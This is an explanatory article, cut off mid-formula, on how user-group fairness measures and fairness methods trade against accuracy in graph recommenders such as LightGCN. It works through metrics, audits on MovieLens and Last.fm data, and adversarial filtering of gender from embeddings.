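# What User-Group Fairness Costs in Accuracy in Graph-Based Recommender Systems

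## How graph recommenders work and how accuracy and group fairness are measured

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person is likely to want, such as films, songs, products or job adverts, from a catalogue too large to browse in full. Many such systems use collaborative filtering, which draws on records of who chose what and assumes that people who made similar choices in the past will keep doing so. Graph-based recommenders treat those records as a network. Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026) count graph-based recommenders among the most widely used collaborative filtering models in *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*.

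A recommender system can serve one group of users well and another badly. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a job platform that keeps sending some users irrelevant vacancies, making it harder for them to find work than for everyone else. Research on the problem has grown quickly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, counted more than sixty papers in leading journals and conferences over about five years. Most remedies change what users are recommended, so they can also change how accurate the recommendations are. Any estimate of the accuracy lost by making a system fairer depends on how researchers measure accuracy and define fairness, and papers in the field differ on both.

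### The interaction graph and LightGCN

An interaction graph has users on one side, items on the other, and an edge wherever a user has chosen an item, for example by buying, playing or rating it. No edge joins two users, so any path from one user to another runs through at least one item. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that a missing edge may mean the user dislikes the item or has never come across it. A recommender has to find the unseen items among the disliked ones.

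Many fairness studies start from LightGCN, a graph recommender that He, Li and colleagues introduced in *LightGCN* (2020). Earlier graph models passed every embedding (the list of numbers that represents a user or an item) through trained weight matrices and a nonlinear function at each step. LightGCN removes both, which improved accuracy by about 16 per cent on average over the model it was based on.

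What remains is averaging over neighbours. LightGCN gives each user and each item a starting embedding, 64 numbers long in the original experiments. It then computes a new embedding for each user from the items that user chose, and a new one for each item from the users who chose it:

$$e_u^{(l+1)}=\sum_{i\in N_u}\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\,e_i^{(l)},\qquad e_i^{(l+1)}=\sum_{u\in N_i}\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_i|}\sqrt{|N_u|}}\,e_u^{(l)}$$

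Here $N_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ has chosen, $N_i$ is the set of users who have chosen item $i$, and $l$ counts the layers, or rounds of averaging. The fraction normalises by degree, which is the number of edges a node has. This stops the embeddings from growing at every layer. When He and colleagues removed the normalisation, training became numerically unstable, and when they kept the square root on one side only, accuracy fell on all three of their datasets.

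Each layer reaches one step further into the graph. After one layer a user's embedding contains the items she chose; after two it contains the other people who chose them. Too many layers cause over-smoothing, in which embeddings become so alike that they no longer tell users apart. LightGCN limits this by averaging over all the layers, including the starting one:

$$e_u=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}e_u^{(l)}$$

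The model computes item embeddings the same way, and three layers are usually enough. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their final embeddings, $\hat y_{ui}=e_u\cdot e_i$, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The model uses this score to rank all the items the user has not yet chosen and recommends the top $K$.

A graph with three users and three films illustrates the arithmetic. Ada has chosen films P and Q, Ben has chosen only Q, and Cleo has chosen only R. The edge between Ada and P has weight $1/(\sqrt2\sqrt1)=0.71$, the edge between Ada and Q has weight $1/(\sqrt2\sqrt2)=0.5$, the edge between Ben and Q has weight 0.71, and the edge between Cleo and R has weight 1. In this example, each embedding has two numbers, and Ben's starts at zero, so his one edge is the only record of his taste.

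| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (1, 0) | (1.21, 0) | (0.75, 0) | (0.99, 0) |
| Ben | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) | (0.35, 0) | (0.35, 0) |
| Cleo | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Film P | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0) | (0.85, 0) | (0.85, 0) |
| Film Q | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0) | (1.10, 0) | (0.87, 0) |
| Film R | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Ben's score for P is 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.30 and his score for R is 0, so the model recommends P. It does so because Ada, who shares his taste for Q, also chose P. He and colleagues give a formula for how strongly one user $v$ pulls on another user $u$ at the second layer:

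$$c_{v\to u}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_v|}}\sum_{i\in N_u\cap N_v}\frac{1}{|N_i|}$$

For Ada's influence on Ben, this comes to 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.35. If ten people had chosen Q instead of two, it would be 0.07, because sharing a popular choice is weak evidence of similar taste. This process can also cause unfairness. If the people who share Ben's choices are mostly men, his embedding will mostly reflect what men choose, even though nobody entered his gender. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation*, describe this as sensitive information spreading along the graph's edges.

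The starting embeddings come from training, and they are the only thing that training adjusts. The usual objective is the Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) loss of Rendle and colleagues. Their argument for it starts from the ambiguity of missing edges. If one labels every chosen item 1 and every other item 0, then a model that fits the data perfectly predicts 0 for precisely the items it is supposed to rank. BPR asks for less. It takes triples of a user, an item $i$ that the user chose and an item $j$ that the user did not, and requires only that $i$ score higher than $j$:

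$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\sigma(d_{uij})+\lambda\lVert E^{(0)}\rVert^2,\qquad d_{uij}=\hat y_{ui}-\hat y_{uj}$$

The sum runs over all such triples. The sigmoid $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the score difference $d_{uij}$ into a probability, and the last term keeps the starting embeddings $E^{(0)}$ small. In the example, Ada's score for P is 0.84 and her score for R is 0, so this triple adds $-\ln\sigma(0.84)=0.36$ to the loss. Equal scores would add 0.69, and a difference of 3 in favor of P would add 0.05. Training adjusts the embeddings slightly with each sampled batch of triples to lower the total loss.

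This loss has no term for user groups, but it gives more weight to active users, because someone with 500 choices contributes roughly ten times as many triples as someone with 50. A larger or more active group therefore has more influence on the embeddings.

### Recall and NDCG

Researchers nearly always test these models offline. They hide part of each user's history, train on the rest, and check how much of the hidden part turns up in the recommendations. Baidya and colleagues, for instance, train on the first 80 per cent of each user's choices in order of time and test on the last 20 per cent. Write $T_u$ for the hidden items, which count as the relevant ones. Recall@K is the share of them that reach the top $K$:

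$$\text{Recall@}K=\frac{|T_u\cap \text{Top}K_u|}{|T_u|}$$

Recall takes no notice of order within the list. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) does. A relevant item at rank $r$ earns $1/\log_2(r+1)$ points, which makes 1 at the top, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.43 at rank 4. Dividing by the points of the best possible list puts the result between 0 and 1:

$$\text{NDCG@}K=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{K}\text{rel}_r/\log_2(r+1)}{\sum_{r=1}^{\min(K,|T_u|)}1/\log_2(r+1)}$$

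where $\text{rel}_r$ is 1 if the item at rank $r$ is relevant and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user has three relevant items, and a recommended list of five has hits at ranks 1 and 4. Recall@5 is 2/3, or 0.67. The list scores 1 + 0.43 = 1.43 and a perfect list would score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so NDCG@5 is also 0.67. Moving the second hit from rank 4 to rank 2 raises NDCG to 1.63/2.13 = 0.77 but leaves recall at 0.67. A fairness method that only reorders items within the top $K$ can therefore lower NDCG without changing recall.

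Scores on real data are far lower than in this example. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, LightGCN reaches an NDCG@10 of about 0.20 on a standard film dataset. Scores are low partly because, as Rampisela notes, evaluators usually treat any item without a recorded choice as irrelevant, so a good suggestion the user never tried counts as a miss. She also reports that splitting the data user by user can let a model train on choices made after the ones it is supposed to predict. Offline scores are sound enough for comparing two models on the same split, but they are weak evidence of user satisfaction and can't be compared across papers that split the data differently.

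### Three things that papers call user fairness

*Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, separates three aims that papers pursue under the one word. The first is equal quality of service, and its measure is the utility gap, the difference in average accuracy between two groups of users:

$$\Delta\text{NDCG}=\left|\text{NDCG}(G_A)-\text{NDCG}(G_D)\right|$$

$G_A$ is the advantaged group, which has the higher average under the base model (the recommender before anyone applies a fairness method), and $G_D$ is the disadvantaged group. The ideal difference between them is zero. The notation ΔNDCG comes from *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024). Work on re-ranking, such as *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), uses the same kind of difference and calls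 it user-oriented group fairness (UGF).

List parity asks instead whether the two groups get similar items. Xu and colleagues compute, for each group $G$ and item $i$, the share of the group's users who have $i$ in their top $K$:

$$f_G(i)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{u\in G}\mathbb 1\left[i\in\text{Top}K_u\right]$$

Every list holds $K$ items, so these shares add up to $K$, and dividing by $K$ gives a probability distribution $p_G$ over items. The measure, demographic parity or DP, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions:

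$$\text{DP}=\tfrac12\sum_i p_0(i)\log\frac{p_0(i)}{m(i)}+\tfrac12\sum_i p_1(i)\log\frac{p_1(i)}{m(i)},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_0+p_1)$$

It is 0 when both groups get every item equally often. When the groups have no item in common, it reaches its maximum, which is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.69 with natural logarithms. The companion measure, equal opportunity (EO), has the same form but counts an item only when it is both in the user's top $K$ and relevant to that user. After normalisation, EO compares which items make up each group's hits but not how many hits each group gets, so it can be 0 even when one group has a tenth as many hits as the other.

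The labels can be confusing because Boratto and colleagues use "demographic parity" to mean a small utility gap. A method that improves demographic parity under one paper's definition may not improve it under another's.

The third aim concerns the embeddings themselves: nobody should be able to read a user's gender or age from them. Wang and colleagues class this as process fairness, which looks at the information a system uses, as opposed to outcome fairness, which looks at what people receive. To measure attribute leakage, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, train a linear classifier to guess the attribute from the embeddings of 80 per cent of users and test it on the remaining 20 per cent. For gender they report the AUC, the area under the classifier's ROC curve. If $c(e)$ is the classifier's score for "woman", then

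$$\text{AUC}=P\big(c(e_u)>c(e_v)\big)\quad\text{for a random woman }u\text{ and a random man }v$$

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect prediction. Plain accuracy would be misleading because about 70 per cent of the users in the data are men, so a classifier that always answered "man" would be right 70 per cent of the time without using the embeddings. On film ratings, Wu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.66 for an older model without graph averaging and 0.70 for a graph model, which is consistent with gender information spreading along the graph's edges.

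An extreme example shows how far the three aims can diverge. Every woman's relevant films are W1 and W2, every man's are M1 and M2, and each list holds two films.

| System | NDCG@2, women | NDCG@2, men | Utility gap | DP (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: each group gets its own two films | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: everyone gets M1 and M2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: everyone gets M1 and W1, in random order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

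System A has no utility gap but the worst possible list parity, while System B has perfect list parity but the largest possible utility gap. System C passes on both measures but is half as accurate as A, and it fails on EO because all the women's hits are W1 and all the men's are M1. Whether similar lists are fair when the groups' tastes differ is a separate question.

Leakage also varies independently of the other measures. If system B gives all users the same embedding, the classifier cannot predict gender from it, so the AUC is 0.5, but women still get nothing they want. If each user's embedding then gains one more number that records gender, and every film has a zero in that position, the dot products and the lists stay the same, but the AUC rises from 0.5 to 1.

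In theory, embeddings that carry no information about gender should produce recommendations that carry none either. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) tested how well fairness in the embeddings predicts fairness in the recommendations. They trained several fairness-treated models on film ratings and measured how well gender and age could be guessed from the embeddings (leakage) and from the recommended lists. The scores were close to 0.5 for the lists but around 0.6 for the embeddings. Models with the same leakage also differed in how much their lists varied between groups. The researchers conclude that leakage gives at best an upper limit on how much an attribute can shape recommendations. Once the lists are neutral, removing more gender and age information from the embeddings is likely to reduce accuracy without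 improving parity.

In the same experiments, Vassøy and colleagues found a problem with list parity. A recommender that offers everyone the most popular items applies the same rule to all users, but its lists still differed between groups. Recommenders normally leave out items a user has already chosen, so a film popular among men is often missing from men's lists and present in women's.

### Accuracy cost and the weight of each group

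Accuracy cost is the percentage change in overall recall or NDCG from the base model to the fairness-treated one:

$$\text{accuracy cost}=100\times\frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{treated}}-\text{NDCG}_{\text{base}}}{\text{NDCG}_{\text{base}}}$$

A negative percentage means a loss of accuracy. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, LightGCN scores 0.2018 in NDCG@10, and the same model with an adversarial fairness method scores 0.1963, a change of −2.7 per cent. At a cut-off of 20, the loss is 3.4 per cent. The difference between the two losses is small, but it shows why every percentage should be reported with its metric and cut-off. The base model also matters, because a fairness method appears to lose little accuracy when the base model was poorly tuned.

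Overall NDCG is an average over users, and with two groups of sizes $n_A$ and $n_D$ it splits up accordingly:

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_D}\,\text{NDCG}(G_A)+\frac{n_D}{n_A+n_D}\,\text{NDCG}(G_D)$$

Much of the disagreement about how much fairness reduces accuracy follows from this line. If 70 per cent of users are men, then of the three systems above, A scores 1 overall, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0.5. Compared with A, B loses less accuracy than C, even though B gives women nothing.

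For a more realistic example, suppose 71.7 per cent of the users in a dataset are men, and NDCG is 0.25 for men and 0.20 for women, which makes the overall score 0.236. A method that raises women's NDCG by 0.02 and lowers men's by 0.01 narrows the gap from 0.05 to 0.02, but it also lowers the overall score by 0.6 per cent, even though women gain twice what men lose. To keep the overall score from falling, men could lose no more than about 0.4 points for each point that women gain. Cutting men's score to 0.20 and leaving women's unchanged, which is known as levelling down, would close the utility gap completely, but it would lower overall NDCG by 15 per cent without improving any woman's recommendations.

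The weights can also favour a fairness method. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) compares a small group of very active users with everybody else, so the disadvantaged group is by far the larger one. According to Baidya and colleagues, the advantaged users were the top 5 per cent. At that ratio, a gain of 0.001 for the majority offsets a loss of up to 0.019 for the minority, and overall accuracy did rise while accuracy for the advantaged users fell. If one study reports a gain in overall accuracy and another reports a loss, the difference may be due only to which group was larger.

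### The standard datasets

Most of the evidence on gender comes from film and music datasets. MovieLens-1M contains about a million film ratings, along with each user's gender, age and occupation. Several datasets from the music site Last.fm have similar names. Lastfm-360K records how often about 360,000 users played each of 290,000 artists, and Xu and colleagues use a subset of about 48,000 users. Boratto and colleagues use Last.FM-1M, a much smaller and denser sample from a different collection.

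| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | Men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 71.7% / 28.3% |
| Lastfm-360K, reduced version | 48,386 | 21,711 | 2,045,305 | about 70% / 30% in the full set |
| Last.FM-1M | 4,546 | 12,492 | 1,082,132 | 78.5% / 21.5% |

Men are the large majority in all three datasets, so the score for men dominates any overall figure. The amount of data per user varies greatly, from 42 interactions in the reduced Lastfm-360K to about 166 ratings in MovieLens-1M and about 238 interactions in Last.FM-1M.

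Gender groups stay the same from study to study, but age groups vary. Boratto and colleagues split MovieLens-1M users at age 33, which puts 43.4 per cent of them in the smaller group, while Vassøy and colleagues' smaller age group holds only 23.6 per cent of the same users. The gaps between age groups in the two papers therefore describe different sets of people.

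## Differences between user groups before any fairness method is applied

An audit measures how accurately a recommender serves each group, without trying to change the results. The gap it finds in the base model is the most that a fairness method can close. Results differ between published audits on which models have large gaps, and sometimes on which group is worse off.

### Nine recommenders on music and film data

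*Measuring Inter-Bias Effects and Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs in GNN-Based Recommender Systems* (Chizari, Tajfar and Moreno-García, 2025) compares nine recommenders on random samples of 100,000 interactions each from LastFM and MovieLens. Four use the interaction graph: NGCF, LightGCN (a simplified version of NGCF), SGL (which adds a self-supervised training task) and DGCF (which tries to separate the different motives behind a user's choices). The other five are ItemKNN, which looks for items similar to those a user has chosen; matrix factorisation (MF), which learns embeddings without averaging over neighbours; and three neural networks, DMF, NeuMF and NNCF.

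Women are the minority in both samples but were not always the disadvantaged group. On LastFM, they received more accurate recommendations than men from most models. LightGCN was the main exception, and DGCF was a smaller one. On MovieLens, women's recommendations were slightly less accurate than men's, except under SGL and when measured by recall.

Earlier audits by the same team suggest that these patterns are unstable. *Quantifying Fairness Disparities in Graph-Based Neural Network Recommender Systems for Protected Groups* (Chizari, Tajfar and colleagues, 2023) found that DGCF had the largest gender gap of the graph models on LastFM, while LightGCN's was fairly small. *Assessing Unfairness in GNN-Based Recommender Systems* (Chizari, Tajfar and Moreno-García, 2024) found significant gender gaps on LastFM only for SGL and LightGCN. A likely reason is sample size, since the test set holds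 only about 10,000 of the 100,000 interactions, and less than half of those come from women. The 2024 audit also split users by gender and age together and found that older women got the worst recommendations on LastFM. There were so few older women that their results would barely affect the average for all women.

The 2025 study also combines the gender gap with item coverage (IC), the share of the catalogue that the model recommends to at least one user. With $M$ standing for NDCG,

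$$\text{NRD}=\frac{M_{\text{men}}}{M_{\text{men}}+M_{\text{women}}},\qquad \text{IB}=\sqrt{\text{NRD}\times(1-\text{IC})}$$

This is a simplified but equivalent form of the published definition. The normalised relative difference (NRD) is 0.5 when both groups get equal accuracy and rises as accuracy for men increases relative to the other group. A higher inter-bias score (IB) is supposed to mean a more biased model.

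| Model | IB at top 10, LastFM | IB at top 10, MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 0.621 | 0.580 |
| MF | 0.070 | 0.695 |
| DMF | 0.636 | 0.563 |
| NeuMF | 0.641 | 0.535 |
| NNCF | 0.639 | 0.569 |
| NGCF | 0.162 | 0.578 |
| SGL | 0.363 | 0.276 |
| LightGCN | 0.339 | 0.568 |
| DGCF | 0.339 | 0.545 |

Chizari and colleagues read these scores as evidence that graph models are no more biased than traditional ones, and sometimes less so. That holds for the combined score, but the score is a weak measure of gender differences. NRD hardly varied between models on LastFM, so the large differences in the LastFM column come almost entirely from coverage. If men and women got equal accuracy, NeuMF's 0.641 would mean a coverage of 18 per cent and MF's 0.070 a coverage of 99 per cent. Under the formula, a model that serves women better than men also scores as less biased than one that serves both equally.

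On MovieLens, MF's IB score of 0.717 at a cut-off of five implies that men's NDCG was at least 5 per cent higher than women's. When both groups have equal accuracy, IB cannot exceed 0.707, even at zero coverage.

### How popular items raise measured accuracy

In the 2025 study, the models with the strongest bias towards popular items also scored highest on accuracy. This is partly because of how accuracy is tested. A few items account for a large share of all choices, and the hidden test items come from the same data, so a popular item is more likely than an obscure one to be among a user's hidden items. A model can therefore score hits by recommending what most people choose, without learning much about the individual user.

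*Fairness in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Kang, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports the size of the differences between user groups for four personalised models trained on MovieLens-1M and two baselines, one that recommends films at random and one that recommends only the most popular films. BPR here means matrix factorisation trained with the BPR loss, and SLIMElastic is a linear model of which items go together.

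| Model | NDCG@10, all | Women | Men | Share of catalogue recommended | Average popularity of recommended films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0.0053 | 99.97% | 208 |
| Most popular | 0.0565 | 0.0460 | 0.0606 | 0.26% | 2,257 |
| NeuMF | 0.0755 | 0.0723 | 0.0768 | 24.3% | 1,427 |
| BPR | 0.0771 | 0.0742 | 0.0782 | 33.3% | 1,380 |
| LightGCN | 0.0785 | 0.0756 | 0.0797 | 34.5% | 1,257 |
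| SLIMElastic | 0.1017 | 0.0963 | 0.1038 | 14.2% | 1,690 |

The most-popular baseline does not personalise its recommendations, but it still reaches 73 per cent of BPR's overall accuracy. Its accuracy is 38 per cent lower than BPR's for women and 23 per cent lower for men. The overall loss, 27 per cent, is close to the men's because most users are men.

Popularity only partly explains accuracy. LightGCN is more accurate than BPR even though it recommends less popular films. On Kang's second dataset, from the book ratings site Book-Crossing, SLIMElastic is again the most accurate model, but its recommendations are less popular on average than BPR's.

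Chizari and colleagues suggest that popularity can hide poor service to a minority, which would explain the small gaps on LastFM. This is possible in principle. Suppose every user has four hidden items, two that everybody likes and two that appeal mainly to the user's own gender. A model that recommends only the shared favourites has a recall of 0.5 for both groups and no gap, although it finds nothing specific to women. A better model might find all four items for men and three for women. The gap would then be 0.25, but recall for women would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75.

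It is unclear whether this happened on LastFM, since the gaps would also be small if the models served both groups about equally well. Evidence from elsewhere points the other way. In *How Fair is Your Diffusion Recommender Model?*, Malitesta, Marras and colleagues (2024) audited eleven recommenders and the same two baselines on MovieLens-1M and on Foursquare Tokyo, which records venue visits by 7,240 people, 88 per cent of them men. The most-popular baseline had the largest gender gap in NDCG on both datasets, as it did in Kang's experiment. Popular items can hide a gap only if both groups like them about equally, and when most users are men, men's choices largely determine which items are popular.

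The accuracy gap between users with different tastes is much wider than the gap between men and women. On Book-Crossing, Kang compared readers who mostly choose bestsellers with readers who mostly choose niche books. LightGCN's NDCG was about twice as high for bestseller readers (0.0388) as for niche readers (0.0186). On MovieLens, the same model's score was only 5 per cent lower for women than for men.

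### Design choices inside graph models

Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2023) asked in *Auditing Consumer- and Producer-Fairness in Graph Collaborative Filtering* which features of a graph model are associated with good results for both users and producers. They tested eight graph models in 48 configurations on purchases from the men's section of Amazon. They divided users into quartiles by number of items chosen, so the audit compares users by activity, not gender. For producers, they measured the share of recommendations that went to less popular (long-tail) items, which also matters to users with unusual tastes.

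The distance a model looks into the graph had a clear effect on accuracy and on the long tail:

| Steps into the graph | Best NDCG@20 | Best long-tail share | Best deviation between user groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0911 | 34.2% | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.0884 | 34.3% | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.0850 | 34.4% | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.0841 | 38.2% | 0.0002 |

The deviation is the average difference in NDCG between the activity groups. Longer paths reach items that the user's nearest neighbours have not chosen, which helps obscure products but lowers accuracy. Longer paths did not change the best result for user fairness. Each cell holds the best value from any model, so the three values in a row do not describe a single system. The four values of 0.0002 all come from DGCF, whose fairness depended heavily on its settings. Such a low deviation is also hard to interpret without the accuracy. Kang's random baseline,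 for example, has almost no gender gap because it serves everyone equally badly.

Larger embeddings helped a little, with most of the gain coming from the increase from 64 to 128 dimensions. Models also differ in how they use a node's neighbours. Some, such as LightGCN, pass embeddings along the edges explicitly, while UltraGCN and GFCF approximate the result. Some models also learn a separate weight for each neighbour.

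The best joint results came from models that pass embeddings explicitly and don't learn weights, particularly LightGCN, NGCF and the closely related LR-GCCF. They recommended a reasonable number of long-tail items, and their accuracy was fairly stable across activity groups. GFCF had the highest NDCG and was also stable, but it recommended few long-tail items. GAT-CF, which learns weights, promoted long-tail items the most, but its accuracy was poor and varied between groups. GCN-CF has the same design as the best models but did badly on accuracy and user fairness. Anelli and colleagues found no design that guaranteed fair treatment of user groups, and the good results often disappeared when the settings changed.

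### Graph models compared with matrix factorisation

The argument that graph models are less fair is based on message passing, which updates each node's embedding from its neighbours and can spread gender information along the edges. Chizari and colleagues write in their 2023 audit that people with the same sensitive attribute tend to connect with one another, so their embeddings become more alike and decisions based on those embeddings differ by group.

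This argument comes from social networks, where people link to one another directly. In an interaction graph, users are connected only through items, so the effect depends on one group choosing some items more often than the other does. The argument also predicts more attribute leakage and less list parity, but neither implies a utility gap. A model that learns what women tend to choose may serve them better than one that treats everyone like the average user.

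Comparing LightGCN with BPR-trained matrix factorisation mostly isolates the effect of averaging, because LightGCN with zero layers is matrix factorisation. Malitesta and colleagues tuned both models, along with two other graph models (UltraGCN and XSimGCL) and DiffRec, which learns to remove noise from users' recorded choices. They report overall NDCG@20 and the absolute gap between women and men. The scores for each group below are calculated from those two numbers and the 28.3 per cent share of women, assuming that men score higher, as they did under every model that Kang tested on the same dataset.

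| Model | MovieLens-1M: NDCG | Gap | Women (derived) | Men (derived) | Tokyo: NDCG | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (BPR) | 0.1294 | 0.0157 | 0.1181 | 0.1338 | 0.1073 | 0.0022 |
| LightGCN | 0.1309 | 0.0143 | 0.1206 | 0.1349 | 0.0987 | 0.0047 |
| UltraGCN | 0.1282 | 0.0137 | 0.1184 | 0.1321 | 0.1085 | 0.0029 |
| XSimGCL | 0.1280 | 0.0134 | 0.1184 | 0.1318 | 0.1137 | 0.0023 |
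| DiffRec | 0.1319 | 0.0203 | 0.1173 | 0.1376 | 0.1153 | 0.0022 |

On MovieLens, all three graph models have a smaller gap than matrix factorisation. In Tokyo, all three have a larger one, although XSimGCL's is larger by only 0.0001. When measured by recall, however, LightGCN's gap in Tokyo is smaller than matrix factorisation's (0.0077 against 0.0094). In Kang's experiment on MovieLens, LightGCN and BPR have practically equal gaps (0.0041 and 0.0040).

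The best support for the message-passing argument comes from groups defined by behaviour. On Book-Crossing, the gap between bestseller and niche readers was 0.0202 under LightGCN and 0.0120 under BPR. Kang suggests that averaging over neighbours amplifies such differences when data are sparse, and the average Book-Crossing user has only 17 interactions. Niche readers still did better under LightGCN (0.0186) than under BPR (0.0162), but the gap grew because bestseller readers gained more.

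The audits as a whole do not support a general rule that graph models treat users less fairly than matrix factorisation. Anelli and colleagues concluded that graph models achieve their accuracy at the expense of user fairness. But when they compared graph models with two classical models on three Amazon datasets, the graph models were more accurate and neither family was clearly fairer to users. In Tokyo, LightGCN's gap is twice XSimGCL's, so the choice of graph model can matter more than whether to use a graph.

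### Switching to another base model

If untreated models differ this much, an operator can try changing the model before adding a fairness constraint. The operator then needs gender data only to measure the gap afterwards, not to train the model. On MovieLens, moving from matrix factorisation to LightGCN raises overall NDCG by 1.2 per cent and narrows the gap by 9 per cent. Both groups gain accuracy, women by 2.1 per cent and men by 0.8 per cent according to the derived scores.

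Neither the gap between women and men nor overall accuracy is a good basis on its own for choosing a model here. XSimGCL has a smaller gap than LightGCN, but its recommendations are less accurate for both groups. DiffRec beats LightGCN by 0.8 per cent overall, but only men benefit, and women's score falls by 2.7 per cent.

A model with a wider gap between groups can still be much more accurate for both. In Kang's experiment, replacing LightGCN with SLIMElastic widens the gender gap from 0.0041 to 0.0075 but raises NDCG by 27 per cent for women and 30 per cent for men. Women using SLIMElastic get more accurate recommendations than men using any of the other models. An operator who kept LightGCN to protect women from a wider gap would therefore give them much less accurate recommendations.

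Such gains may not carry over to other data, or even to another test on the same data. SLIMElastic was the most accurate model in Kang's experiment, but when Malitesta and colleagues tested EASE, a closely related linear model, on MovieLens-1M, it came last among the personalised models and below even the most-popular baseline. They split the data by time, and Kang used a different split. On the Tokyo data, the switch from matrix factorisation to LightGCN that helped both groups on MovieLens lowers NDCG by 8 per cent and more than doubles the gap. Moving from LightGCN to XSimGCL raises NDCG by 15 per cent and halves the gap. Both groups gain, whichever was ahead, because the increase in accuracy is far larger than the gap under either model. Popov (2025) found that models that add background knowledge about the items offered some fairness benefits on MovieLens-1M without a major loss of accuracy,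 though no model was best on everything.

Small differences between models need repeated runs before anyone acts on them. Kang used a single random seed and no significance tests, so the 0.0001 difference between the gaps of LightGCN and BPR could easily be due to chance. The gain from SLIMElastic is far larger, and it affects how a fairness method should be judged. A method that reduces LightGCN's accuracy by only 3 per cent would still leave it, on Kang's data, about 25 per cent less accurate than untreated SLIMElastic.

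## Hiding gender and age from user embeddings by adversarial training

Some methods try to remove gender, age or occupation from the embeddings so that recommendations cannot depend on them. Switching to another base model does not achieve this, because the new model can still learn users' gender. *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (Bose and Hamilton, 2019) motivates the approach with an imagined button that reads "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". A user who presses it expects the same recommendations whatever their gender. FairGo (Wu et al., 2021) adapts the idea to the interaction graph. Newer methods have surpassed both, though some still use the same training objective.

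### Gender information in a user's neighbourhood

Wu and colleagues tested for leakage on MovieLens-1M in both the user's own embedding and the embeddings near it in the interaction graph. They separately averaged the embeddings one, two and three steps away and trained a classifier to guess the user's gender from each average. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 means random guessing.

| Input to the classifier | Matrix factorisation | Graph model |
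|---|---|---|
| The user's own embedding | 0.662 | 0.704 |
| Films the user rated (first order) | 0.618 | 0.680 |
| Other users who rated those films (second order) | 0.510 | 0.581 |
| Films that those users rated (third order) | 0.500 | 0.513 |

Under the graph model, the films a user has rated predict gender almost as well as the user's own embedding. Training places a film that mostly women watch close to the women who watch it, so the film's embedding also carries gender information. This signal weakens with distance in the graph because the averages include more people. On MovieLens, two steps reach about 10 per cent of all nodes, and at three steps the neighbourhoods of different users largely overlap.

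If an operator removes gender information only from the user embeddings, anyone who knows which films a user watched can average those films' embeddings and guess the user's gender nearly as well as before. Gender information can also get back into the user embeddings, since a graph model computes them from item embeddings.

Bose and Hamilton point out, however, that if the model's only input about a user is her embedding, and that embedding is fully independent of gender, then her scores are also independent of gender, whatever the films' embeddings contain. Removing gender information from her neighbourhood in the graph therefore matters for the recommendations only because real filters are imperfect, though it matters for privacy in any case.

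### Filters, discriminators and the minimax objective

Bose and Hamilton give each sensitive attribute its own filter, a small neural network that takes an embedding and returns an altered one. If a user wants both gender and age hidden, the system averages the outputs of the two filters. During training, each filter is turned on or off at random with equal probability, so the filters learn to work in any combination. On Reddit data with ten attributes to hide, combinations that had never occurred in training raised the leakage AUC by only 0.025.

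The filters learn what to remove by training against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to predict the attribute from the filtered embedding. Training alternates between the two, first improving the discriminator's predictions and then adjusting the filter so that those predictions fail. Bose and Hamilton updated the discriminator five times for every update of the main model, because otherwise it predicted too poorly for the filter to learn from it.

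FairGo keeps this scheme but starts from the finished embeddings of any base model, so nobody has to retrain the recommender. It filters items as well as users. It also summarises each user's neighbourhood as the average of the filtered embeddings $f_v$ of the films she rated, weighted by her ratings $r_{uv}$:

$$p_u=\frac{\sum_{v\in N_u} r_{uv}\,f_v}{\sum_{v\in N_u} r_{uv}}$$

Discrimination then takes place on two inputs, the user's filtered embedding $f_u$ and the neighbourhood summary $p_u$. For a single attribute $x_u$, such as gender, the objective is

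$$\max_{\text{filters}}\ \min_{D}\quad -\sum_{(u,v)}(r_{uv}-\hat r_{uv})^2\;-\;\lambda\sum_u\big[\ln D(x_u\mid f_u)+\ln D(x_u\mid p_u)\big]$$

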